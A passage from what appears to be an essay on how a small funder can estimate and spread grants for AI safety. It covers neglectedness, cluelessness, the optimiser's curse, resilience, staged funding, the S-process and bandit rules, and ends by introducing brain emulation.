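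Some evidence supports the rule. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be linear. Cotton-Barratt found this pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly linearly while spending on them has grown exponentially. He noted that it is unclear whether this is entirely because researchers made the easy discoveries first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported in 1978 the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries.

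The rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and where one discovery is worth much more than all the others. This is a problem for a funder looking for small new fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. If benefit grew with the square root of money in both imaginary fields, with the same constants, the small field's advantage would fall from 50 times to five. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, but the comparison shows how much the advantage depends on the way benefit grows with money.

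In Cotton-Barratt's argument, *R* is all the resources that people have ever put into a field, because earlier spending used up the easy problems. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by current annual spending. The two measures give similar rankings for fields that have grown at similar rates, but they can differ a lot for a field that was once large and has since shrunk. Such a field may look neglected by the second measure even though researchers solved its easy problems decades ago.

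### How far a grant moves a date

Most research that one funder doesn't pay for will happen eventually, so Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of extra research now by how much further ahead it would put a field at each later date. A simple rule follows for the date of a particular result. Suppose a field makes progress in proportion to its spending, spends *R* a year, and needs a total of *X* to reach some result. Without a grant it gets there after *X*/*R* years. A one-off grant of *G* means that the field has to find only *X* − *G* from its ordinary budget, which takes (*X* − *G*)/*R* years. The grant brings the result forward by:

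*X*/*R* − (*X* − *G*)/*R* = *G*/*R* years

A $5 million grant in a field that spends $50 million a year brings the result forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The four largest technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026. In a field that spends that much each year, the same grant brings the result forward by less than four minutes.

*X* drops out of the calculation, so a funder can use the rule without knowing how much work remains. But if spending is growing, *R* has to be the spending rate when the result arrives, because everyone else's money still comes in on schedule and the grant replaces the last $5 million needed to finish. If the $50 million field grows by half every year and reaches the result in five years, it will then be spending about $380 million a year, and the grant will have saved about five days. A funder who divides by today's budget will overestimate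 its influence on any fast-growing field.

Five weeks may not sound like much, but it can affect which of two things happens first. Suppose a safety method might be ready anywhere from five years before a dangerous AI system to five years after it, with every gap in between equally likely. Moving the method forward by a tenth of a year then has a 1% chance of getting it finished in time. If having the method in time would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the $5 million has reduced that chance by one in ten thousand. A funder who cares enough about the outcome may think this a bargain. (These figures are also invented.)

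The rule gives only a starting estimate, and in practice most of its assumptions fail somewhere:

- **Bottlenecks.** As in Sandberg's model of brain emulation, money brings a result forward only if it speeds up whatever will be ready last. If the grant pays for that step and nobody else was going to, it could save years.
- **Scarce people.** Suppose the grant hires ten researchers, but eight of them leave jobs on the same problem and their employers can't replace them. The field gains two researchers, and five weeks becomes one.
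- **Minimum scale.** Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. If a testing laboratory costs $20 million, a $5 million grant towards it is useless unless somebody else pays the rest. If others have already promised $15 million, the same grant produces a whole laboratory. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns may increase with money at very small scales, though it isn't sure, and that this is more common inside a single organisation than across a whole problem.
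- **Other donors.** Other funders may respond to the grant by withdrawing $3 million of their own, which leaves the field with an extra $2 million and a gain of about two weeks. What they do with the $3 million also matters, since they might spend it on something just as good. A grant can also attract money, if it shows that a project works.

The rule also treats every dollar in a field as equally productive. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A funder who found a project ten times as productive as the average dollar in the $50 million field would bring the result forward by a year. Small organisations often hope to do this by knowing one subject well enough to spot what larger funders miss. But skill at picking projects would hardly help in the largest field, where even a project a hundred times as productive as the average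 dollar would bring the result forward by only about six hours.

### When a small group is enough

The calculations so far treat a grant as a small addition to a large total, but sometimes a small group can complete a project on its own. Yudkowsky (2008), an AI researcher, distinguished in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* between local strategies, which one group with enough talent and money can carry out, and majoritarian ones, which work only if most members of a much larger group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, go along.

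Majoritarian strategies take years of enormous effort. Their supporters have to build a movement, get it recognised as a force in public policy and then defeat its opponents. They also need luck and a public already willing to listen. Yudkowsky warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had an impact and leave out the vast majority that came to nothing, so people who learn about politics from history will overestimate a movement's chances. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but still much easier than achieving a global political change.

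A funder that gives $5 million a year would need twenty years to give $100 million, so even a local strategy can be too big for one small organisation. The distinction is still useful because it helps the funder see who else has to act before a grant does any good.

Suppose a researcher uses a small grant to find a way to train safer AI models at no extra cost to developers. Once she publishes it, companies can adopt it for their own reasons, and the grant may have been enough. Now suppose her method works equally well but makes every model 30% more expensive to run. A company that adopts it alone will lose customers to those that don't. She has still solved the technical problem, but getting every major developer to use the method probably requires a law or an agreement between them.

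A small group is most likely to be enough when the task is cheap, others can copy the result freely, and those who ignore it can't undo the benefit. Better security software nearly meets these conditions, since an organisation that installs it gets some protection even if others don't. A ban on a dangerous kind of training fails the last one, because one company or country that breaks it could do great harm.

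The answer also depends on whether the first superhuman AI system settles the outcome. If it does, one developer using the right method at the right time could be enough. If a dozen developers build superhuman systems over several years, and a dangerous system from any of them could cause a catastrophe, every developer has to use the method. People who expect the first system to be decisive therefore have a reason to favour small technical grants, though they still have to get the method to the right developer.

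Some projects fall between Yudkowsky's two types. A few specialists can write a safety standard for a few hundred thousand dollars, but the standard matters only if a government or the main companies adopt it, so a funder can infer very little about the project's leverage from its low price. If the chance of adoption is 2%, the funder should multiply the standard's value if adopted by 0.02 before comparing the project with others.

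### Why a field may be small

The most serious objection to looking for neglected fields is that other people may have good reasons for staying away. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other funders have bad reasons for it. Its example is ageing, which in some way causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent the physical causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve.

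The 1/*R* rule gives the wrong answer if funders have already taken difficulty into account. If sensible funders move their money between fields until the next dollar does equal good in all of them, *k*/*R* is the same everywhere. A field with $10 million then has a *k* one hundredth as large as that of a field with $1 billion, so it offers the same leverage despite looking a hundred times more neglected.

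Many funders aren't trying to do the most good, and those who are trying disagree about what is good. 80,000 Hours argues that a donor who cares about something ten times as much as most people do should expect to have about ten times as much impact there, by the donor's own values. Its main example is the interests of future generations, which it thinks society dramatically undervalues. The argument fits AI safety fairly well. Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent failures that annoy their customers, but weaker ones to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't their customers.

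For the same reason, a small charitable budget doesn't always mean that little work is being done on a problem. 80,000 Hours uses the term "indirect effort" for work that helps with a problem by accident or out of self-interest, and thinks that most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. In AI, every company that sells a chatbot is already working on getting it to follow instructions, but a charity that funds such research might conclude that the problem is neglected because very few other charities fund it.

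The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement give neglectedness too much weight with very little justification. Defenders can reply that budgets vary much more than tractability does. 80,000 Hours compares about $300 billion a year for global health with less than $100 million for tackling factory farming, a difference of at least 3,000 times. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability usually varies less than this. If so, differences in budget will often outweigh differences in tractability. But someone who thinks a neglected problem has no feasible plan of attack can reject the assumptions behind this conclusion.

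In the two imaginary fields, an extra $1 million produced a gain of 0.1 in the small field if *k* was 1, and 0.002 in the large one. Suppose a funder suspects that the small field is small because its problem is hopeless, and puts the chance of this, which would make *k* zero, at 80%. The expected gain is still 0.02, ten times the gain in the large field, and the small field remains the better bet unless the chance that it is tractable falls below 2%. This strongly supports the leverage approach, but it depends on logarithmic returns. With the square-root curve that Wagner-Döbler found in new fields, the gain in the small field is only five times that in the large one if *k* is 1, so the small field becomes the worse bet once the chance that it is tractable falls below 20%. A day of asking specialists why nobody works on a problem could easily move a funder's estimate across that threshold.

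A funder can also make great progress on a problem that hardly matters. Some writers define "leverage" as tractability multiplied by neglectedness, meaning the share of a problem that one more dollar solves. This definition leaves out importance, so a $200,000 grant that halves the errors in a safety test has high leverage even if no company uses the test. Small funders may be particularly prone to funding such work, because small, well-defined problems give quick results that look good in an annual report.

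A related mistake is to define a problem too narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must be scored using the same definition. A foundation could count only the five people who study deception in one unusual type of AI model, but measure the problem's scale by the whole danger from deceptive AI. If only one powerful system in a hundred is likely to be of that type, the foundation has overstated its leverage about a hundredfold.

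### A published estimate for AI safety work

Published calculations of this kind are rare for AI safety. In comments on the forum post *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, whose title refers to a charity evaluator, Claire Zabel wrote in September 2025 that AI changes much faster than global health, so estimates go out of date sooner and are less useful. Austin Chen added in April 2026 that he and Marcus Abramovitch had analysed the cost-effectiveness of YouTubers who cover AI safety, but that Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, had no other estimates on the way.

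*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) estimates the value of adding one early-career researcher to the field. It combines the risk from AI, the tractability of reducing it, the chance that someone else would have done the same work, and the population at stake. It expresses the result as the donation to GiveWell's charities that would do as much good. With inputs the author believes are very conservative, one researcher is worth a few million dollars a year in such donations. The author warns that the result is very sensitive to some unknown parameters and provides a calculator for readers to try their own values.

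A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such an estimate works. If there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, and one researcher's work for a year removes a millionth of that risk, the work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have done the same work, the expected reduction is one in twenty million. With 8 billion people at stake, that is 400 expected lives saved. If a good global health charity can save a life for $5,000, the researcher's year is worth the same as a $2 million donation to that charity.

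The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. The ranges are invented too.

| Input | Starting value | Low and high values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 1% to 50% | $200,000 to $10 million |
| Share of that risk removed by one researcher-year | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | $2,000 to $20 million |
| Chance that nobody else would have done the work | 50% | 10% to 90% | $400,000 to $3.6 million |
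| People at stake | 8 billion | 8 billion to 8 trillion | $2 million to $2 billion |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. Population has a very large effect, mainly because people disagree about whether to count future generations, and no research will settle that. For a funder who counts only people alive today, tractability affects the result most. It also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has observed how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

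The estimate is for one year of a researcher's work, so a funder has to convert it into dollars. If a year's salary and overheads cost $200,000, then on the simplified numbers above a grant does about ten times as much good as the same donation to global health. This assumes the grant puts an additional person to work. In a field with plenty of money and too few good applicants, the $200,000 might only raise the salary of someone already there, and the tenfold advantage would disappear.

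A larger gap in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* is that it omits the chance that safety work is harmful. The author hadn't thought of this until a commenter suggested it, and asked whether to add an input for it. The commenter doubted that adjusting the model was the right response, and advised people not to start a career in AI safety unless they could explain why such work had done harm in the past and how they would avoid doing more. In the simplified calculation, a 30% chance that the researcher's work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it reduces the expected value from $2 million to $800,000, and a 50% chance reduces it to zero.

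## The case for robust and varied grants when leverage is unknown

A grant meant to lower the risk from AI usually works through a chain of steps. For example, a foundation pays a researcher, who finds a better test for dangerous abilities. An AI company adopts the test, notices a problem and delays a release, and governments use the extra time to prepare. As an invented example, suppose the funder's estimate for each of these five steps could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, its estimate for the whole chain could be wrong by a factor of about 12 in either direction, or 243 if all five errors went the same way. The funder would then have little basis for ranking two grants whose estimates differ by a factor of five.

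Any of the steps could also have the opposite effect. The company might pass the test, feel reassured and release its next model sooner. If each step has a 10% chance of working backwards, the whole chain works in the intended direction about 66% of the time, since two reversals cancel out. If each step has a 20% chance, the figure falls to 54%.

People who prefer robust options accept that grants aimed at transformative AI have effects, but doubt that anyone can reliably rank most of these grants by impact. They would rather fund several kinds of work that are useful under many assumptions than spend a whole budget on the grant with the highest estimated impact.

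### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates two kinds of ignorance about consequences. She points out that helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives affect the world for thousands of years. These effects almost certainly matter more than the help itself. They probably don't cancel out, because the sum of many independent random effects tends to grow with their number.

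Greaves thinks this *simple cluelessness* is harmless. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.)

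*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are specific reasons to think that one action will have better long-run effects than another, specific reasons to think that it will have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children it saves, but saving them also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are too different to cancel by symmetry.

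A grant for AI safety research can easily meet the same conditions. The research may make a dangerous system safer, but it may also make AI products more reliable, so that companies earn more and build the next system sooner. There is no comparable reason to think that refusing the grant would have those effects.

Greaves considered representing this kind of ignorance with a set of probability functions instead of one. Imagine a funder who considers two probability functions equally reasonable. On the first, a grant is worth 3 units more than doing nothing, and on the second it is worth 2 units less (these numbers are also invented). Under the rule Greaves calls liberal, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better on every function, so the funder may make the grant or refuse it. Under her restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative is better on any function,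 so the funder may do neither. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether each action is permissible. She thought this was the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

She was less sure that the problem is deep. A sceptic can say that a rational person just settles on a probability and acts on it. People also face strong reasons on both sides, with no agreed way to weigh them, when they choose a degree, take a job or decide whether to have children, and most make these decisions without becoming paralysed.

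Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument further in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a series of posts from 2025. He uses "unawareness" to mean that people have never thought of some consequences of their actions and can imagine others only in outline. A funder might consider the outcome "humans keep control of AI and settle other planets", but this covers many futures, some wonderful and some terrible.

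DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of the series that shares its title with Greaves's paper, gives the argument three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
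3. Their understanding of the consequences of every action is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

DiGiovanni rejects the objection that consequences nobody has thought of should cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether their overall effect is good or bad is different from knowing that they balance. Discovering one new consequence should also change what people believe about those they haven't yet discovered, and the discovery process is biased, for instance towards ideas that people find interesting.

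The argument doesn't rule out acting with confidence on familiar problems, such as fixing a bridge. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgment when they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. Funders trying to influence transformative AI have neither advantage if they care about everything that might follow from it. A funder that only aims to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is in a better position because it can ignore the value of distant futures, but it still has to predict the effects of its grants on a new technology.

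### Refusing to fund is also a choice

A foundation can't escape this uncertainty by keeping its money. If it turns down a safety researcher, she may take a job making AI more capable, leave the field, or find another funder and do the same work. The effects of refusing could last as long as those of the grant, and the foundation understands them no better, so cluelessness is no reason to prefer doing nothing.

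DiGiovanni accepts that people always have to choose something, but replies that this doesn't give them an impartial reason to choose one option over another. One commenter on his post argued that this makes no practical difference, because if the cluelessness argument is right, no alternative is better than what a person already planned to do, so they might as well do it. Another replied that the argument challenges the person's original reasons for the plan.

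The first commenter seems right that a funder who cares only about doing the most good impartially loses nothing by acting on its best guess. But few people have only one value, and DiGiovanni points out that honesty and compassion can still guide them when total consequences can't. He also thinks that someone who sets aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably prioritise causes with nearer-term benefits. A foundation that took this advice might stop funding AI work altogether and buy bednets instead.

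The cluelessness argument is also a problem for people who use it to defend robust grants. If nobody can compare any two actions, nobody can say that a varied set of grants is better than one large bet. DiGiovanni argues that existing approaches to choosing priorities are not robust to unawareness. He allows that people should take cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, if they think those steps avoid the problem. But a funder can't use the full argument against other people's estimates and exempt its own favourite projects.

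So far nobody has persuaded the main participants that there is a way around DiGiovanni's argument. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited critiques of it in August. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that people submitted 76 essays, but the three judges did not significantly change their minds and did not award a special prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

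One of the prize-winning essays, Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, is still useful for grantmaking. Vinding proposed that one option can be better justified than another to a greater or lesser degree. As an example, he measured this degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths.

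In an invented example, doing nothing has an expected value between −1 and 1, an ambitious grant between −10 and 14, and a modest grant between −2 and 4. The ambitious grant has a midpoint of 2 and a half-width of 12, so its score against doing nothing is 2 ÷ (12 + 1), or about 0.15. The modest grant has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 3, so it scores 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.25. The modest grant is better justified by this measure, although its midpoint is lower. One judge objected that the ends of such ranges are so hopelessly fuzzy that people often couldn't calculate even the degree of justification. *A case for ignoring unawareness* reaches a similar preference in a different way, by recommending that people favour simple and robust arguments over complicated ones.

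These replies assume that estimates contain some information, and the best case for robust grants probably needs the same assumption. Proponents of such grants can then argue that funders trust their highest estimates too much, a claim funders can check with arithmetic.

### The optimiser's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006. If someone makes several uncertain estimates and picks the highest, that estimate will probably be too high, even when the method has no bias. The top option tends to rank first partly because it is good and partly because it was overestimated.

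If ten grants are each worth 1 unit, and the funder estimates each with a typical error of 3 units, equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest estimate will be about 5.6 on average. With a hundred such grants it will be about 8.5, so looking at more applications makes the funder overestimate its top-rated grant by more, unless it corrects for this.

The correction combines each estimate with what the funder would have believed before seeing it. Let *m* be the average value of grants of this kind and *s* the standard deviation of their true values. Let *x* be the estimate for a particular grant and *e* the standard deviation of its error. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, then:

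adjusted estimate = *m* + [*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)] × (*x* − *m*)

The fraction in brackets is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. Here are two imaginary grants from a field where *m* = 1 and *s* = 1:

| | Estimate (*x*) | Error (*e*) | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative grant | 11 | 3 | 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 |
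| Well-understood grant | 3 | 0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 |

The speculative grant looked almost four times as good, but after the correction it is the worse of the two.

Splitting the budget may also lose less value than it first appears to. A funder who splits it equally would expect 7 units instead of 11 on the original figures, a loss of 36%, but 2.3 instead of 2.6 on the adjusted figures, a loss of about 12%.

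But the reversal depends on *s*, which a funder often has to guess. If the true values of grants in the field have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the speculative grant has an adjusted value of 6 and the well-understood one stays just under 3. The ranking changes when *s* is about 1.4. Someone who believes that the best projects are many times better than the average can therefore accept the formula and still back the speculative grant. The assumption of a normal distribution also matters, because it implies that extremely good grants are very rare. If a few grants are in fact a hundred times better than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be accurate, and the funder should shrink it less.

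A global health funder can get some idea of *m* and *s* from earlier programmes, but grants that aim to prevent a catastrophe from superhuman AI have no comparable record. Without such a record, a funder has good reason to distrust an estimate of 11 because of the optimiser's curse, but can't work out exactly how much to lower it.

### Deciding what counts as protective

A funder can't say how much good a defensive technology will do, but differential technology development appears to require only that it tell defensive technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that even this is easy.

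In the 1980s, many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make nuclear war more likely, even though a shield sounds purely defensive. If the United States could survive retaliation, it might be more willing to strike first, and the Soviet Union might act rashly because it feared such a strike.

Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer, are a similar case. Nielsen has heard some thoughtful, well-informed people call them "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Some who see them as defensive told him the interfaces could help humans keep up with superhuman AI. But the interfaces could also let companies or governments influence people's thoughts. A funder who asks only one group of experts may not learn that there is a dispute.

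Nielsen thinks some technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, clearly reduce risk. The long-run effects of new technologies are harder to judge, and those are what differential development was supposed to help with. He was tempted to give up on long-range foresight and adopt a "just-in-time" approach, dealing with problems that are imminent or that people already have strong models of, but he didn't go as far as recommending it. He more firmly advised regularly re-evaluating whether a technology is protective, getting independent judgments from varied sources, and studying which past technologies had surprising effects.

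His account of when markets make things safe can also help a funder decide what to work on and what to leave to AI companies, without forecasting which technology will win. After three crashes within a year, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Customers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on other people, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure.

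Waiting for a problem to become clear avoids paying for solutions to problems that never arise, but it only works if there is enough time between the warning and the harm. For example, a foundation might need six months to choose a grant, and the people it funds might need another six months to hire a team and a year to produce something useful. If the problem becomes clear eighteen months before a dangerous system arrives, the solution comes six months late. This timetable is invented, but few research grants move much faster. A funder can shorten the delay by supporting a team that already has the skills and computers it would need, but it then has to pay before it knows what the problem is.

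### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should be the main aim of AI policy. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Others expect superintelligence soon, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the disagreement will end quickly, so they look for policies that both sides can support.

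They use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Examples include better computer security, systems for reporting AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They mainly argue against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted developers. They think this would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society dependent on a few systems whose failure could affect everyone.

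Resilience projects suit a small funder because it can support them without knowing what will go wrong. Securing a hospital's computers helps protect it against hostile governments, criminals using AI models, and AI systems acting on their own. A fast vaccine programme helps whether a virus comes from a laboratory or a bat. These projects are also useful if transformative AI arrives late or proves harmless, and the funder can observe some of the benefits within a few years.

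The argument supports building defences more strongly than it supports leaving powerful AI widely available. Extra computer security does little harm under any forecast. But if a system capable of killing millions of people could arrive suddenly, restricting access to it might be worth the loss of competition. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against such restrictions relies partly on their own forecast of gradual change.

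Resilience is also least valuable if the decisive period is short. An incident-reporting system might need four years for companies to join, reports to accumulate and engineers to change how they work. If the decisive period begins in two years, most of the benefit will come too late. Society can also recover only if the first major failure leaves it able to respond. If a superhuman system could get past every defence at once, preventing its release would matter much more than being able to repair the damage. A funder who expects this should accept a less certain grant aimed directly at the system, while one who expects a long series of smaller failures should favour resilience.

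### Dividing money between worldviews

One way for a funder to act on this case is to divide its budget between worldviews, meaning broad sets of beliefs about what matters and how the future will go. Open Philanthropy calls this worldview diversification. A foundation might spend part of its money on what would do the most good if the first superhuman system determines how the future goes, and another part on what would do the most good if many systems arrive gradually.

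A foundation might give these views probabilities of 60% and 40%. If each view recommends a different field, both fields have the same potential, nobody else funds either, and returns are logarithmic, the best split is 60% and 40%. Giving everything to the field favored by the more likely view would leave the other with nothing, even though the first dollars in a field are the most productive.

Deciding what counts as a worldview is the hard part. A foundation that treats "AI matters most" as one view but lists five versions of "global health matters most" separately might give AI a sixth of its budget just because of how it wrote the list. It can reduce the problem by assigning probabilities to the views before dividing the money, but then it has to make some of the estimates it hoped to avoid.

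### Paying in stages

Staged funding means making a small grant first and deciding on the rest after seeing results. It is most useful when a funder can't tell promising projects from poor ones in advance but can tell them apart cheaply after a trial.

For example, five projects might cost $1 million each, with only one of them likely to be any good. Funding all five would cost $5 million for one good project. Alternatively, the funder could spend $100,000 on a pilot for each, then pay the remaining $900,000 only to those that pass. If pilots identify good and bad projects correctly 80% of the time, an average of 1.6 projects will pass, and the total cost will be $1.94 million. There is a 20% chance of rejecting the good one, so the cost per good project is about $2.4 million, still less than half of $5 million. (The prices and probabilities are illustrative.)

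The prizes at a two-day workshop on brain emulation worked similarly. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), participants voted for the most promising projects, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The runner-up group wanted to emulate a very simple set of neurons and check that the copy had captured a memory. The group estimated this would cost between $550,000 and just under $1 million, plus building costs. Its $2,000 paid for someone's time to write a full specification and apply for funding. A grant of that size can at least help a funder find out whether a proposal still makes sense when written out in detail.

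Funding in stages takes time, however. If a pilot lasts a year and the decisive period starts in two, only a year remains for the main grant to achieve anything. Projects that show results quickly will also do better in pilots than projects whose value appears late, so a funder who relies on stages may end up with grants that are easy to test.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly directs the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses the S-process to combine the views of several recommenders. Each recommender reads applications and states how valuable money would be to each applicant and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small amounts. Each amount goes to the applicant for whom that recommender thinks more money would be most valuable, allowing for what everyone has already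 given. The recommenders discuss the results and can revise their numbers.

Here is a simplified round with two recommenders, three applicants and $600,000. The invented figures show how much each recommender values the first, second and third $100,000 an applicant receives.

| Applicant | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment laboratory | 10, 7, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Policy group | 6, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 2 |
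| Computer security project | 5, 4, 3 | 9, 8, 6 |

Recommender 1 first gives $100,000 to the laboratory, where it is worth 10. Recommender 2 gives $100,000 to the security project, where it is worth 9. On their second turns, they each give another $100,000 to the same applicants, where it is worth 7 and 8 respectively. On the third turn, Recommender 1 thinks another $100,000 would be worth only 4 to the laboratory but 6 to the policy group, and switches. Recommender 2 stays with the security project. The laboratory ends up with $200,000, the policy group with $100,000 and the security project with $300,000.

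If the fund had asked each recommender to name a favourite and split the money, the policy group would have received nothing. An applicant can be nobody's favourite and still be the best place for the next $100,000, and the fund can see this by asking how value declines. Because the recommenders take turns, they also don't need a common scale. Recommender 1 could multiply every number by ten without changing the result.

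The process allows one enthusiastic recommender to fund a project that the others consider worthless. This helps unusual ideas, which a committee that requires agreement would probably reject. But it also makes the process prone to the optimiser's curse. If six recommenders each make an independent error of about 3 units, the highest estimate for a project worth 1 unit will average about 4.8, and the recommender with that estimate may well fund it. The risk is more serious for projects that could do harm, since one mistaken supporter is enough to get them funded. Discussion between recommenders should help, as long as those who see a danger speak up before the grant is made.

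### Treating grants as a multi-armed bandit

The project that came third at the 2023 workshop proposed a more mathematical way to spread money. The group wanted to know which brain-computer interfaces could help make AI safe, but nobody had tested most of the possible approaches. It described the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying machines to learn how well they pay (exploring) and playing the one that has paid best so far (exploiting).

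The group suggested an *upper confidence bound*, a rule that gives each option a score based on how good it could plausibly be. A standard version is:

score = average result so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of grants so far, *n* is the number given to this option, and results lie between 0 and 1. The second term is large for options that the funder has hardly tried. The funder gives the next grant to the option with the highest score.

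For instance, after 20 grants a funder might have these imaginary results:

| Approach | Grants so far | Average result | Bonus for uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| B | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

The next grant goes to C, which has the worst record but the fewest trials. If that grant fails completely, C's score falls to about 1.62, which is still the highest, so C gets the following grant too. After a second complete failure, C's score falls to about 1.39 and the funder funds B next. Over time, the weaker approaches receive a shrinking share of the grants.

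According to Foresight Institute's report, the group said this would maximise the probability of overall success. The usual mathematical result is weaker, showing only that the total loss from not always choosing the best option grows slowly with the number of trials, provided each option's average payoff stays the same and results come back after each trial.

These conditions might roughly hold for the experiments the group had in mind. It expected the first ones to cost less than $1 million each and take under six months. It planned to run many in parallel before narrowing them down. A funder could complete about six rounds in three years.

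Most grants for AI safety give much slower feedback. If a grant takes three years to produce results, a funder may have to make its next twenty grants before learning anything from it. A funder that applied the rule mechanically would keep picking C until a result came in, so it would have to adjust the rule or spread its grants deliberately. By the time the results arrive, they may concern AI models that nobody uses any more.

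A funder also can't observe the payoff it wants, which is a lower chance of catastrophe. It has to score something else, such as whether a method worked in an experiment or whether a company adopted it. If that score is a poor guide to the risk, the rule will direct money towards grants that score well, even if they do little to reduce the risk. A gambler can lose on a bad machine and try another, but a funder can't experiment this way with a project whose failure might cause a catastrophe.

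### Whether a very small funder should diversify

Investors diversify because a single bad loss could ruin them. A funder that wants to improve the world has less reason to worry about its own record, because it makes little difference to the world which foundation's grant succeeds. If a hundred foundations each stake everything on one risky grant, the world still has a varied set of grants.

The foundation described earlier gave probabilities of 60% and 40% to two worldviews, each favouring a different field. If other funders already provide $30 million to each field and the foundation has $5 million, its ideal division of the $65 million total would be $39 million for the first field and $26 million for the second. The second field already has more than that, so the foundation should give all $5 million to the first. It would split its budget only if the first field reached its ideal share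 before the money ran out.

Diversifying also has drawbacks for a very small funder. A funder that gives $200,000 a year could make ten grants of $20,000, but each would need someone to read an application, check the applicant and follow the results. Few researchers can leave their jobs for $20,000. One grant of $200,000 might pay for a full year's work, and the funder would have time to learn the subject properly.

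This reasoning depends on other funders being varied. Many AI safety funders read the same reports, ask the same experts and know one another. If ten of them notice the same $2 million gap and each gives $1 million, that area will receive five times what it needed while other areas get nothing. A small funder should therefore ask the others what they have funded and what they are about to fund, and agree with them on who will fill which gap.

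A small funder should also diversify when it provides a large share of a field's money. If it provides half the money for a subject with three research groups, choosing only one of them may do serious damage, since the others could close before anyone learns which approach works. When it provides only one dollar in a thousand, it can usually leave variety to other funders and choose the one or two projects it understands best.

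## Whether developing brain emulation first would lower the risk

Whole brain emulation is the most fully worked-out case of a small funder trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. The plan is to develop emulation before de novo AI, so that human minds running on computers can help build de novo AI, which would be more alien. This only makes sense if emulation is a safer way to start and if someone can speed it up without helping a more dangerous technology just as much.

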